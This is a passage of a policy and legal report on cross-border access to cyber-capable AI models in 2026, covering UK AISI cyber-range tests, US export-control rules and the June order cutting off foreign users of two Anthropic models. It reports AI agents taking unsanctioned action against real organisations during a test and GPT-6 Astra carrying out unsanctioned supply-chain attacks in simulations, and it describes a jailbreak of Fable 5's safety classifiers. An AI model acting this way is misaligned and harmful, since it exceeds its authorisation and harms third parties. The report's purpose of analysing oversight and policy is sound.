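# Cross-Border Access to AI Models with Offensive Cyber Capability: Export Controls, EU Law and Company Rules

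## What cyber-capable models are and how they reach organisations abroad

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, built the best-known ones of 2026. Anthropic supplies its Claude Mythos models only to organisations it has approved, which makes them restricted-access models. OpenAI sells its GPT-6 Astra models to the public with safeguards against their use in cyberattacks, and users who want more of the models' cyber capability must pass extra vetting.

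Many organisations that want these models for defence are outside the United States. Their access depends on American export controls and national-security reviews, EU law, the licensing offices of individual European countries, and each company's own rules. Lawmakers wrote most of the export rules with physical goods and ordinary software in mind.

### What the models do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of that mistake. A single exploit is rarely enough to take over a company's network. The attacker maps the machines, breaks into one, collects any passwords stored on it, uses them to log in to the next machine, and repeats the process until one of the stolen accounts belongs to an administrator.

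A language model carries out a cyberattack in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program (the scaffold) runs it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. Models read and write in fragments of words called tokens, and companies charge by the token. A long attack can use tens of millions of them.

Defenders need the same skill as attackers. A bank that wants to know whether its payment system is safe has to look for flaws much as an attacker would. It often wants a working exploit too, because that proves the flaw is real and should be fixed first. This makes it hard for a developer to remove a model's offensive ability without also weakening its defensive ability.

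Attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes within hours. Defenders can take much longer to fix it. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. A model that attackers and defenders receive on the same day therefore probably helps attackers first. Anthropic responded to this problem in April 2026 by giving a small group of important organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems. The group was mainly American, and Semafor reported that it included no organisation based in the EU.

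### The British test results

The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Its most realistic test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports how the first Mythos model performed on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to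 complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial machinery.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, chance alone would produce an improvement at least as large on The Last Ones nearly one time in five. The successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had completed it before.

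The institute also uses a set of shorter, self-contained tasks to estimate the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the set could barely measure the limit of its ability.

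So AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for office, management and research machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal. The models got a machine loaded with attack tools but no login credentials. Their only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's administrator.

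GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines was the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Either price is well below a day's pay for a human specialist. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

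OpenAI judged in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level. One way for a model to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to an independent check on that condition, with one large reservation about where the models started.

### What a simulated range leaves out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but nobody watches or responds to the alerts. The institute had to switch off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. The network is small, with no cloud services or real users, and its patches date from before September 2026.

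Zero Energy also hardly tested whether the models could break into a network, which is a large part of a real attack. A misconfigured router let them pose as machines inside the network, so they reached protected systems without first breaking into anything. Mathur quotes the institute's term for this, "assumed compromise", in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

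AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. The test network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one, but a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could still improve the score.

Active defence seems to make a big difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers in simulated networks had success rates of 41–100% when undefended and 0–55% when an AI defender was present. The best model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than either Astra, so the exact figures may not carry over. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security-testing company Irregular. Neither model solved any challenge in the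 top grade.

None of the AI use that the NCSC had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the centre's November 2026 annual review. But attackers do not need one if existing methods work. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the centre commonly finds.

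### Five routes across a border

The institute tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's reply that this was a pre-release version and that the one on sale has stricter protections. Those protections can be relied on only while OpenAI runs the model, because much of the protection comes from filters, account checks and monitoring in the service around it. Anyone who holds the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, can run it without these measures. How much control anyone keeps over a model therefore depends on how it goes abroad.

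| Route | What crosses the border | Who can cut it off | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer of weights to a chosen recipient | The model itself, as files | The supplier or its government, until the files leave; after that, only the recipient | No reliable recall |
| Remote access through the developer | Requests and answers | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | Minutes after the decision |
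| Remote access through a cloud reseller | Requests and answers, and sometimes the weights, to the reseller's data centre | The reseller; the developer, by withdrawing the model or enforcing its contract | Minutes for the whole service; longer for one customer whom the developer cannot identify |
| Supply to a government tester | Usually requests and answers, sometimes to a model without safeguards | The developer, if it runs the model; the agency, if it holds the weights | Minutes in the one case, no reliable recall in the other |
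| Public download | The weights, to anyone | The hosting site can delete its own copy; nobody can delete the rest | Never, in practice |

Remote access through the developer is the easiest kind of access to stop. The developer can close one account or every account in a country. A government can also order the developer to cut off access, as the US government did in June 2026 for foreign users of two Anthropic models. However, users who lose access still know about any flaws they have already found.

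When a customer uses a model through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon or Microsoft, the contract is with the reseller, and the developer may not know who the customer is. The reseller may also keep the model's weights in data centres in several countries. In that case the weights have already been transferred between countries, even though the customer only connects to the model over a network.

Government testers are few, but they often need the most dangerous version of a model because safeguards would hide what it can do. Their tests are not always contained either. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

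Anyone may download the weights of open-weight models. In the institute's July comparison, the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skill, so restricting a closed model delays access to similar capability by roughly that long.

### Export licences and the three tests

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. When an exporter applies, officials consider the item, destination, recipient and purpose, then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Most trade needs no licence, but where the law requires one, exporting without it is illegal even if officials would have granted it.

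Rules differ in whether they depend on the user's location (a location test), the user's citizenship (a nationality test) or who owns or controls the organisation (an ownership test). Ownership tests often use the location of the ultimate parent company's headquarters.

Classifying users by location, nationality or their employer's ownership often gives different answers. A Chinese citizen who works in Munich for a German carmaker is German by location and ownership but Chinese by nationality. A Singaporean who works in Singapore for a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is Singaporean by location and nationality but Chinese by ownership. A supplier that checks only internet addresses will see Munich and Singapore, and will miss the first user's nationality and the ownership of the second user's employer, both of which might matter to an export officer.

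American chip rules use two of the tests. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A November 2026 rule extends the ownership test to chips in data centres that remotely rent large amounts of computing power to such companies.

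Ownership is the least clear of the tests, and specialist lawyers describe this rule differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes customers "owned or controlled by" individuals in the listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions only the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent. A Singapore firm whose sole owner is a private person in Shanghai would be covered under the first description but not the second. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the licence requirement depends on headquarters, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, also expects exporters to keep records of data centres' checks on who owns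 or controls their customers. This record-keeping expectation is probably the source of the confusion.

Under the American "deemed export" rule, a person's nationality can matter even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country.

Permission under one country's rules does not replace permission required by another's. US export law still applies to American items when they move between foreign countries, and the chip rule applies even to American components inside foreign-made products. Suppose an American developer sells a model through a data centre in Ireland to a Dutch bank, whose staff in Mumbai also log in. US export law may apply because the model is American. The EU's AI Act will normally apply because the developer has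 supplied the model in the EU. An EU country's licensing office may have to approve the transfer if controlled software or technology goes on to India, and Indian law governs how the staff use the model there. A refusal by the US government can therefore stop the sale even if the EU and Dutch authorities would have allowed it.

### Main events of 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to a small group of organisations.
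- **April:** AISI reports the first complete takeover of its 32-step range.
- **13 May:** AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview has completed both of its ranges.
- **2 June:** Semafor reports that Anthropic will offer the EU access to Mythos.
- **12 June:** A US government order cuts off foreign users of two Anthropic models.
- **23 June:** The press reports a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, in Euronews' *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (2026).
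- **1 September:** OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" cyber level, two days before the rollout begins.
- **10 September:** The European Commission confirms that ENISA has access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).
- **11 September:** Manufacturers in the EU market come under a duty to report actively exploited flaws.
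- **11 September:** ENISA is testing GPT-6 Astra as well, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
- **28 September:** AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.
- **15 November:** BIS (2026) releases its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which takes effect on 19 November.
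- **Mid-November:** OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra to the public.
- **Late November:** An AI-assisted attack disables online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days.
- **1 December:** AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

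## US export-control rules for AI models and remote use

Under US export law, sending a model's weights to a foreign bank is an export, but letting the bank query the model on a server in Virginia generally is not, because the model never leaves the country. Neither normally needs a licence at present under the general rules. The Commerce Department wrote a control on weights in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

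### Which items the rules cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply only to an item that is "subject to the EAR", which it can be in four ways:

- It is in the United States, whoever made it.
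- It is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- A foreign company made it, but controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%.
- A foreign company made it using certain American technology or equipment. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule.

Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are subject to the EAR because American companies made them, and they would still be subject to it if they were hosted in a data centre in Frankfurt. A model that a French company trains in Paris is usually not subject to the EAR, even if the company uses American chips.

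Many items subject to the EAR need no licence. Whether an item needs one depends partly on its classification in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. In the code 4D004, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the D for software; an E in the same place would stand for technology. Anything subject to the EAR but absent from the list is called EAR99. An exporter can send EAR99 items to most customers without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to people and companies on government blacklists, or for forbidden uses such as work on nuclear weapons. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for specified transactions that would not otherwise need one.

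Model weights do not clearly fit the EAR's definition of either software or technology. Software means programs, which are instructions a computer can carry out, and technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Weights are numbers that a program reads to produce text. BIS classified them as technology when it wrote its control for them. Now that the control has been removed, no entry lists weights, and a general-purpose model is most likely EAR99.

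### Exports, re-exports and releases

An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, such as a developer in San Francisco sending model weights to London. If the London recipient copies the weights to Dublin, that is a re-export. If one Irish company then passes them to another, or starts using them for a different purpose, that is an in-country transfer. Each step can need its own licence.

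Technology and source code can also be exported through a "release", which happens when a foreign national reads, sees or hears the controlled content. A release inside the United States triggers the deemed-export rule, which does not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists webinars, phone calls, computer access and factory tours among the ways a company can make a release by accident.

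The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled, machine-readable form of a program, so whether it covers model weights depends on whether they are technology or more like object code. If they are technology, giving a Chinese engineer in California access to the weight files is an export to China. The distinction makes little difference while weights are EAR99, but it would matter as soon as the government controlled them again.

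Someone who needs a licence to send a file also needs one to send a password or decryption key, if they know it will let the recipient open the file without authorisation. Sending or storing properly encrypted files abroad does not count as an export, as long as nobody else can decrypt them on the way and the company does not deliberately store them in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. This helps a developer keep backups abroad, but it probably does not help much with running a service from a foreign data centre, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

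### Published material

Published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, apart from some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns. Material counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public, for example by posting it on an open website, without restricting how people pass it on.

This exclusion takes most open-weight models outside the regulations. It does not cover a model that anyone may use but nobody may download. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but keeps the weights private, so the model is unpublished for this purpose. The exclusion is less clear when a developer asks users to accept a licence that forbids certain uses or limits redistribution, because a strict reader could call that a restriction on passing the weights on.

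A developer that gives its model weights to one carefully vetted bank in Amsterdam has made an export, for which the government could require a licence, but if it publishes the same weights for everyone, they fall outside the EAR. This is odd from a security point of view. The exclusion protects scientific publishing and free speech, and it made good sense for papers and textbooks, but it is harder to defend for a file that can carry out an attack.

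### Whether a model counts as an intrusion tool

The US control list includes entries for hacking tools. These come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of dual-use items, and the EU has nearly identical entries. BIS first proposed the American versions in 2015. Security researchers objected that the draft would make it illegal to share ordinary defensive work across borders, and a revised version did not take effect until March 2022.

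The controls depend on the definition of "intrusion software", which is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Most exploits that cyber-capable models write would fit this definition.

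However, the entries control the tools and technology behind intrusion software, not intrusion software itself. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver it, and entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing it. The drafters chose this approach partly so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

A lawyer for Anthropic or OpenAI would have a strong argument that 4D004 does not apply to the company's cyber-capable models, even though they generate intrusion software. The argument rests on the phrase "specially designed", which the EAR defines to exclude software that its maker developed for general purposes, without a particular type of product in mind. Both companies sell the same models for writing letters and fixing spreadsheets, and the models' skill at attacking computers comes largely from their skill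 at programming. The lawyer could also argue that weights are not "software".

The argument is weaker for a version that the developer has trained further on exploit writing, because 4D004 also covers software "modified" for the purpose. It is weaker still for a scaffold that exists only to run a model against target networks, since a scaffold is plainly a program and may do little except generate and deliver attacks. A company could therefore have an EAR99 model and a controlled scaffold in the same product. A tool that generates exploits meets the wording whether criminals or a bank's own testers use it.

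Exporters could send even a controlled tool to most European customers without a licence. BIS's Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception covers these entries and applies to most countries. A German bank or the German government's cybersecurity agency could receive the tool under this exception. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from the system's owner or operator.

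The exception does not cover Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria, or government users in a long list of countries that includes China and Saudi Arabia, with narrow carve-outs. Most private users in China and Russia are also excluded, but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies there remain eligible, as does anyone who receives the item to fix a flaw or respond to an attack. Eligibility therefore depends on the customer's location, type and purpose, which is much closer to how AI companies vet their cyber users than anything else in the EAR.

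### A query from Berlin to Virginia

Suppose a security engineer in Berlin asks a model hosted in Virginia to find a flaw in her company's payment system. The model runs on chips in Virginia, and she receives its answer but not its weights.

BIS dealt with similar arrangements in three advisory opinions, which are letters interpreting the rules at a company's request. In January 2009 it advised that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. If the customer moves controlled data abroad through the service, the customer is the exporter. In January 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to staff, advising that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign-national administrators see customers' controlled data in the course of their work, because the provider is not the exporter of that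 data.

The third opinion, from 2014, reaffirmed the 2009 position. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes how BIS has extended that position to software. A company that hosts a program on an American server for foreigners to use remotely does not export the program, provided that the users cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

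On this reading, the engineer's query is not an export of the model, and would not be one even if she were in Beijing or the model were on the control list. The June 2026 order nevertheless cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, so its legal grounds are unclear.

The condition about code and technology is a problem for cyber-capable models, though. A spreadsheet program on a server returns the customer's own figures, but one of these models may send a working exploit, and an explanation of how to build the next one, out of the United States. The exploit is probably EAR99, because the control list does not cover intrusion software itself. The explanation may be technology for developing intrusion software, which entry 4E001.c controls unless it serves to disclose a flaw to whoever must fix it or to respond to an attack. The cybersecurity exception would cover the engineer in Berlin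 in any case, but it might not cover a private security firm in Beijing.

It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In 2009 BIS was considering a customer who brings data to a rented machine. A model generates text on the developer's computers, and the customer may not know what it will contain. The developer therefore looks more like an exporter than a cloud provider did in 2009. None of the three opinions settles this, because BIS wrote them years before anyone sold access to a language model that could write exploits. Advisory opinions are also easy to change, because they are the agency's interpretations, not legislation.

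A few other restrictions apply whether or not an export takes place. Americans may not knowingly provide services that support foreign weapons of mass destruction or the military intelligence agencies of China, Russia and some other countries. An American developer that knowingly let a Chinese military intelligence unit use its model would probably break this rule, even if it never exported the model's weights. Treasury sanctions separately forbid many dealings with Iran and other targets.

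### 4E091, the control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the only export control written specifically for model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to manage the global spread of advanced chips and models. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, about five times outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.

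Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a rule under which sending the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to any user in any country would need a licence or an exception. Officials would review applications for sensitive countries with a presumption of refusal. A related foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain weights that foreign companies trained abroad using advanced American chips.

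BIS exempted published weights, in line with the general exclusion. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time a developer released a more powerful open-weight model.

As a control on cyber-capable models, 4E091 had two weaknesses. First, its threshold was set in training operations, which measure how much computing went into a model but indicate little about how well it attacks computers. A smaller model trained intensively on exploits could have stayed below the threshold. Second, the entry covered transfers of weights, so under the advisory opinions a foreigner could still have queried a controlled model running in Virginia. The entry would have mattered most for copies in foreign data centres and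 for government testers who wanted the weights themselves.

The rule also treated EU member states differently. According to Mondaq, only ten of the 27 were among the close allies that could receive advanced chips under a special licence exception. The ten included the Netherlands and Germany but not Poland or Austria.

None of this took effect in practice. In May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so the United States had an unenforced control on model weights throughout the 2026 argument over Mythos. The November 2026 rule deleted the text and left the country with no control on weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists both 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule among the deletions.

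### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The same document that removed the control on weights added one on rented computing power. Chinese companies barred from buying the best American chips could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

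BIS had already begun to deal with this through licence conditions. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) in January required buyers of certain licensed chips in China to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule applies to data centres worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new control in section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if all of the following are true:

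- It knows that the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States.
- The data centre provides, or will provide, computing power to companies covered by the ownership test in the older chip rules, such as those with a headquarters or parent in China.
- That computing power exceeds 12 million "aggregate TPP".

TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. The formula is

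TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' TPPs. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s exceed the limit.

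*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) calls the threshold notably low, and arithmetic supports this. Running at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for training, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that 4E091 took as its threshold. A cluster at the limit is far too small to train a leading model, but it could run one for a great many users, and BIS includes both training and running advanced models among its concerns.

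"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a chip seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. It must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. BIS also adds together sites that share work over a digital link, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, so splitting the chips among several buildings does not help.

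The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain one. BIS considers applications case by case. The only exclusion is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

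### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act supports all of this. Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a chip's computing power does not move any item, as BIS itself advised in 2009, and the company renting it out may be a Malaysian firm with no American staff. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to its powers, which suggests that BIS did not believe it already had that power.

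BIS has tied the licence to the chips, which are unquestionably subject to the EAR. An in-country transfer includes a change in how someone uses an item, so a data centre that switches its chips to a forbidden use has made a transfer even if the chips never move. Its argument is strong for a new shipment, where the seller knows what the chips are for. It is weaker for an operator who has owned the chips for two years and signs a new customer. It is weakest for data centres that must seek a licence to continue an existing service, because their use of the chips has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition those licences would lift.

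Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this rule has always covered chips for a data centre where such an entity used more than half the computing power, and it invites companies that exported such chips without a licence to report themselves. Many companies had relied on the opposite reading. The 2009 opinion and the government's own requests for a new law gave them good reason to do so.

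A court may never settle the matter. The 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review of government agencies, so a challenger would be left with narrower arguments, such as that BIS acted wholly outside its powers. Companies that need BIS licences for the rest of their business are also reluctant to sue it.

### Why the rule does not reach most uses of a model

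The November rule controls who benefits from American chips in foreign data centres, but it does not restrict who may use an American model. It does not cover the query from Berlin, both because the engineer's employer is German and because the chips are in Virginia. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the rule's text does not cover them. A Chinese company could therefore use a model in Virginia, or even rent the chips themselves there, without triggering section 744.24.

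According to a BIS explanation quoted by Holland & Knight, the rule also applies when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If an American developer rents chips in Malaysia and uses them to serve a Chinese-owned company, that computing power may count towards the threshold. A developer with many such customers in one region would have to track how much computing power it uses to serve them.

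The rule is nearly irrelevant to cyberattacks because its threshold is hundreds of chips. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest test cost $168, which buys very little time on 758 H100s. The rule can slow a company that wants to build its own models, but it cannot stop one from using somebody else's model to break into a bank's network.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill that BIS wanted, would go much further. It would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access and would extend the existing penalties to it. The bill defines "remote access" as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition applies if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national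 security or foreign policy.

The bill could cover model weights, although most of the debate about it concerns chips. An "item" in the 2018 act can be a commodity, software or technology, and weights are one of these on either view of what they are. The engineer in Berlin is a foreign person who uses an item in Virginia through the internet. If the bill became law, the Secretary could therefore require a licence for her query after making the necessary finding about risk. The bill would replace the reasoning of the advisory opinions for any item the department chose to control. It would not ban anything by itself, because BIS would still have to write a rule, and the department would have to keep the relevant congressional committees informed.

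The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and WilmerHale reported in mid-November that it had not become law. A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported in June.

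Congress may enact some of the Remote Access Security Act's ideas through another bill. On 4 December 2026 Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As reported, those provisions concern chips, so they could settle much of the dispute over the November rule without giving BIS any power over queries to a model. If the Senate does not act on the Remote Access Security Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

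## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. The department had never used export law this way, and its legal grounds were weak, particularly for a worldwide requirement.

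### The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the public version. Its main protection against misuse for hacking is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such protections.

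Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something inside that margin, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when the controls ended.

According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considers the finding minor. It says that weaker models identified the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get the order withdrawn. An administration official gave Axios a more alarming version, relayed by 9to5Mac, in which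 another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The two versions may well describe the same finding, since Fable is Mythos with more safeguards.

It is also unclear whether the government had agreed to the release. Axios reported, without naming a source, that the administration had tried to stop it and failed. A Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cites an unnamed person close to Anthropic who claimed that the government helped test Fable 5 and then approved it.

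### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

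Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could get the models. Both reports could be true, because he seems to have named the kind of risk the law requires without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

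The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. As written, it also applied to staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

### Why American users lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have been quick but insufficient. The law firm Steptoe traces the problem to the deemed-export rule, which extended the licence requirement to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic cannot use an internet address to tell a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague. Business accounts make the problem worse, because Anthropic may know which company holds an account but not who is using it.

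Anthropic would have had to collect and check users' identity documents that evening to keep serving Americans. This explanation comes from an interested party, but it is easy to believe, and the five senators who later questioned the order repeated it without reservation. If Lutnick had used a location test instead, Anthropic could probably have kept Fable 5 running for people in the United States.

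The explanation may also hold for Mythos 5, though less obviously, because that model had only a few vetted partners. Those partners are organisations, and many of their security staff are presumably foreign nationals. The department's second letter expressly exempted the partners' foreign employees, which suggests that employing foreign nationals was a real obstacle.

### How the two models came back

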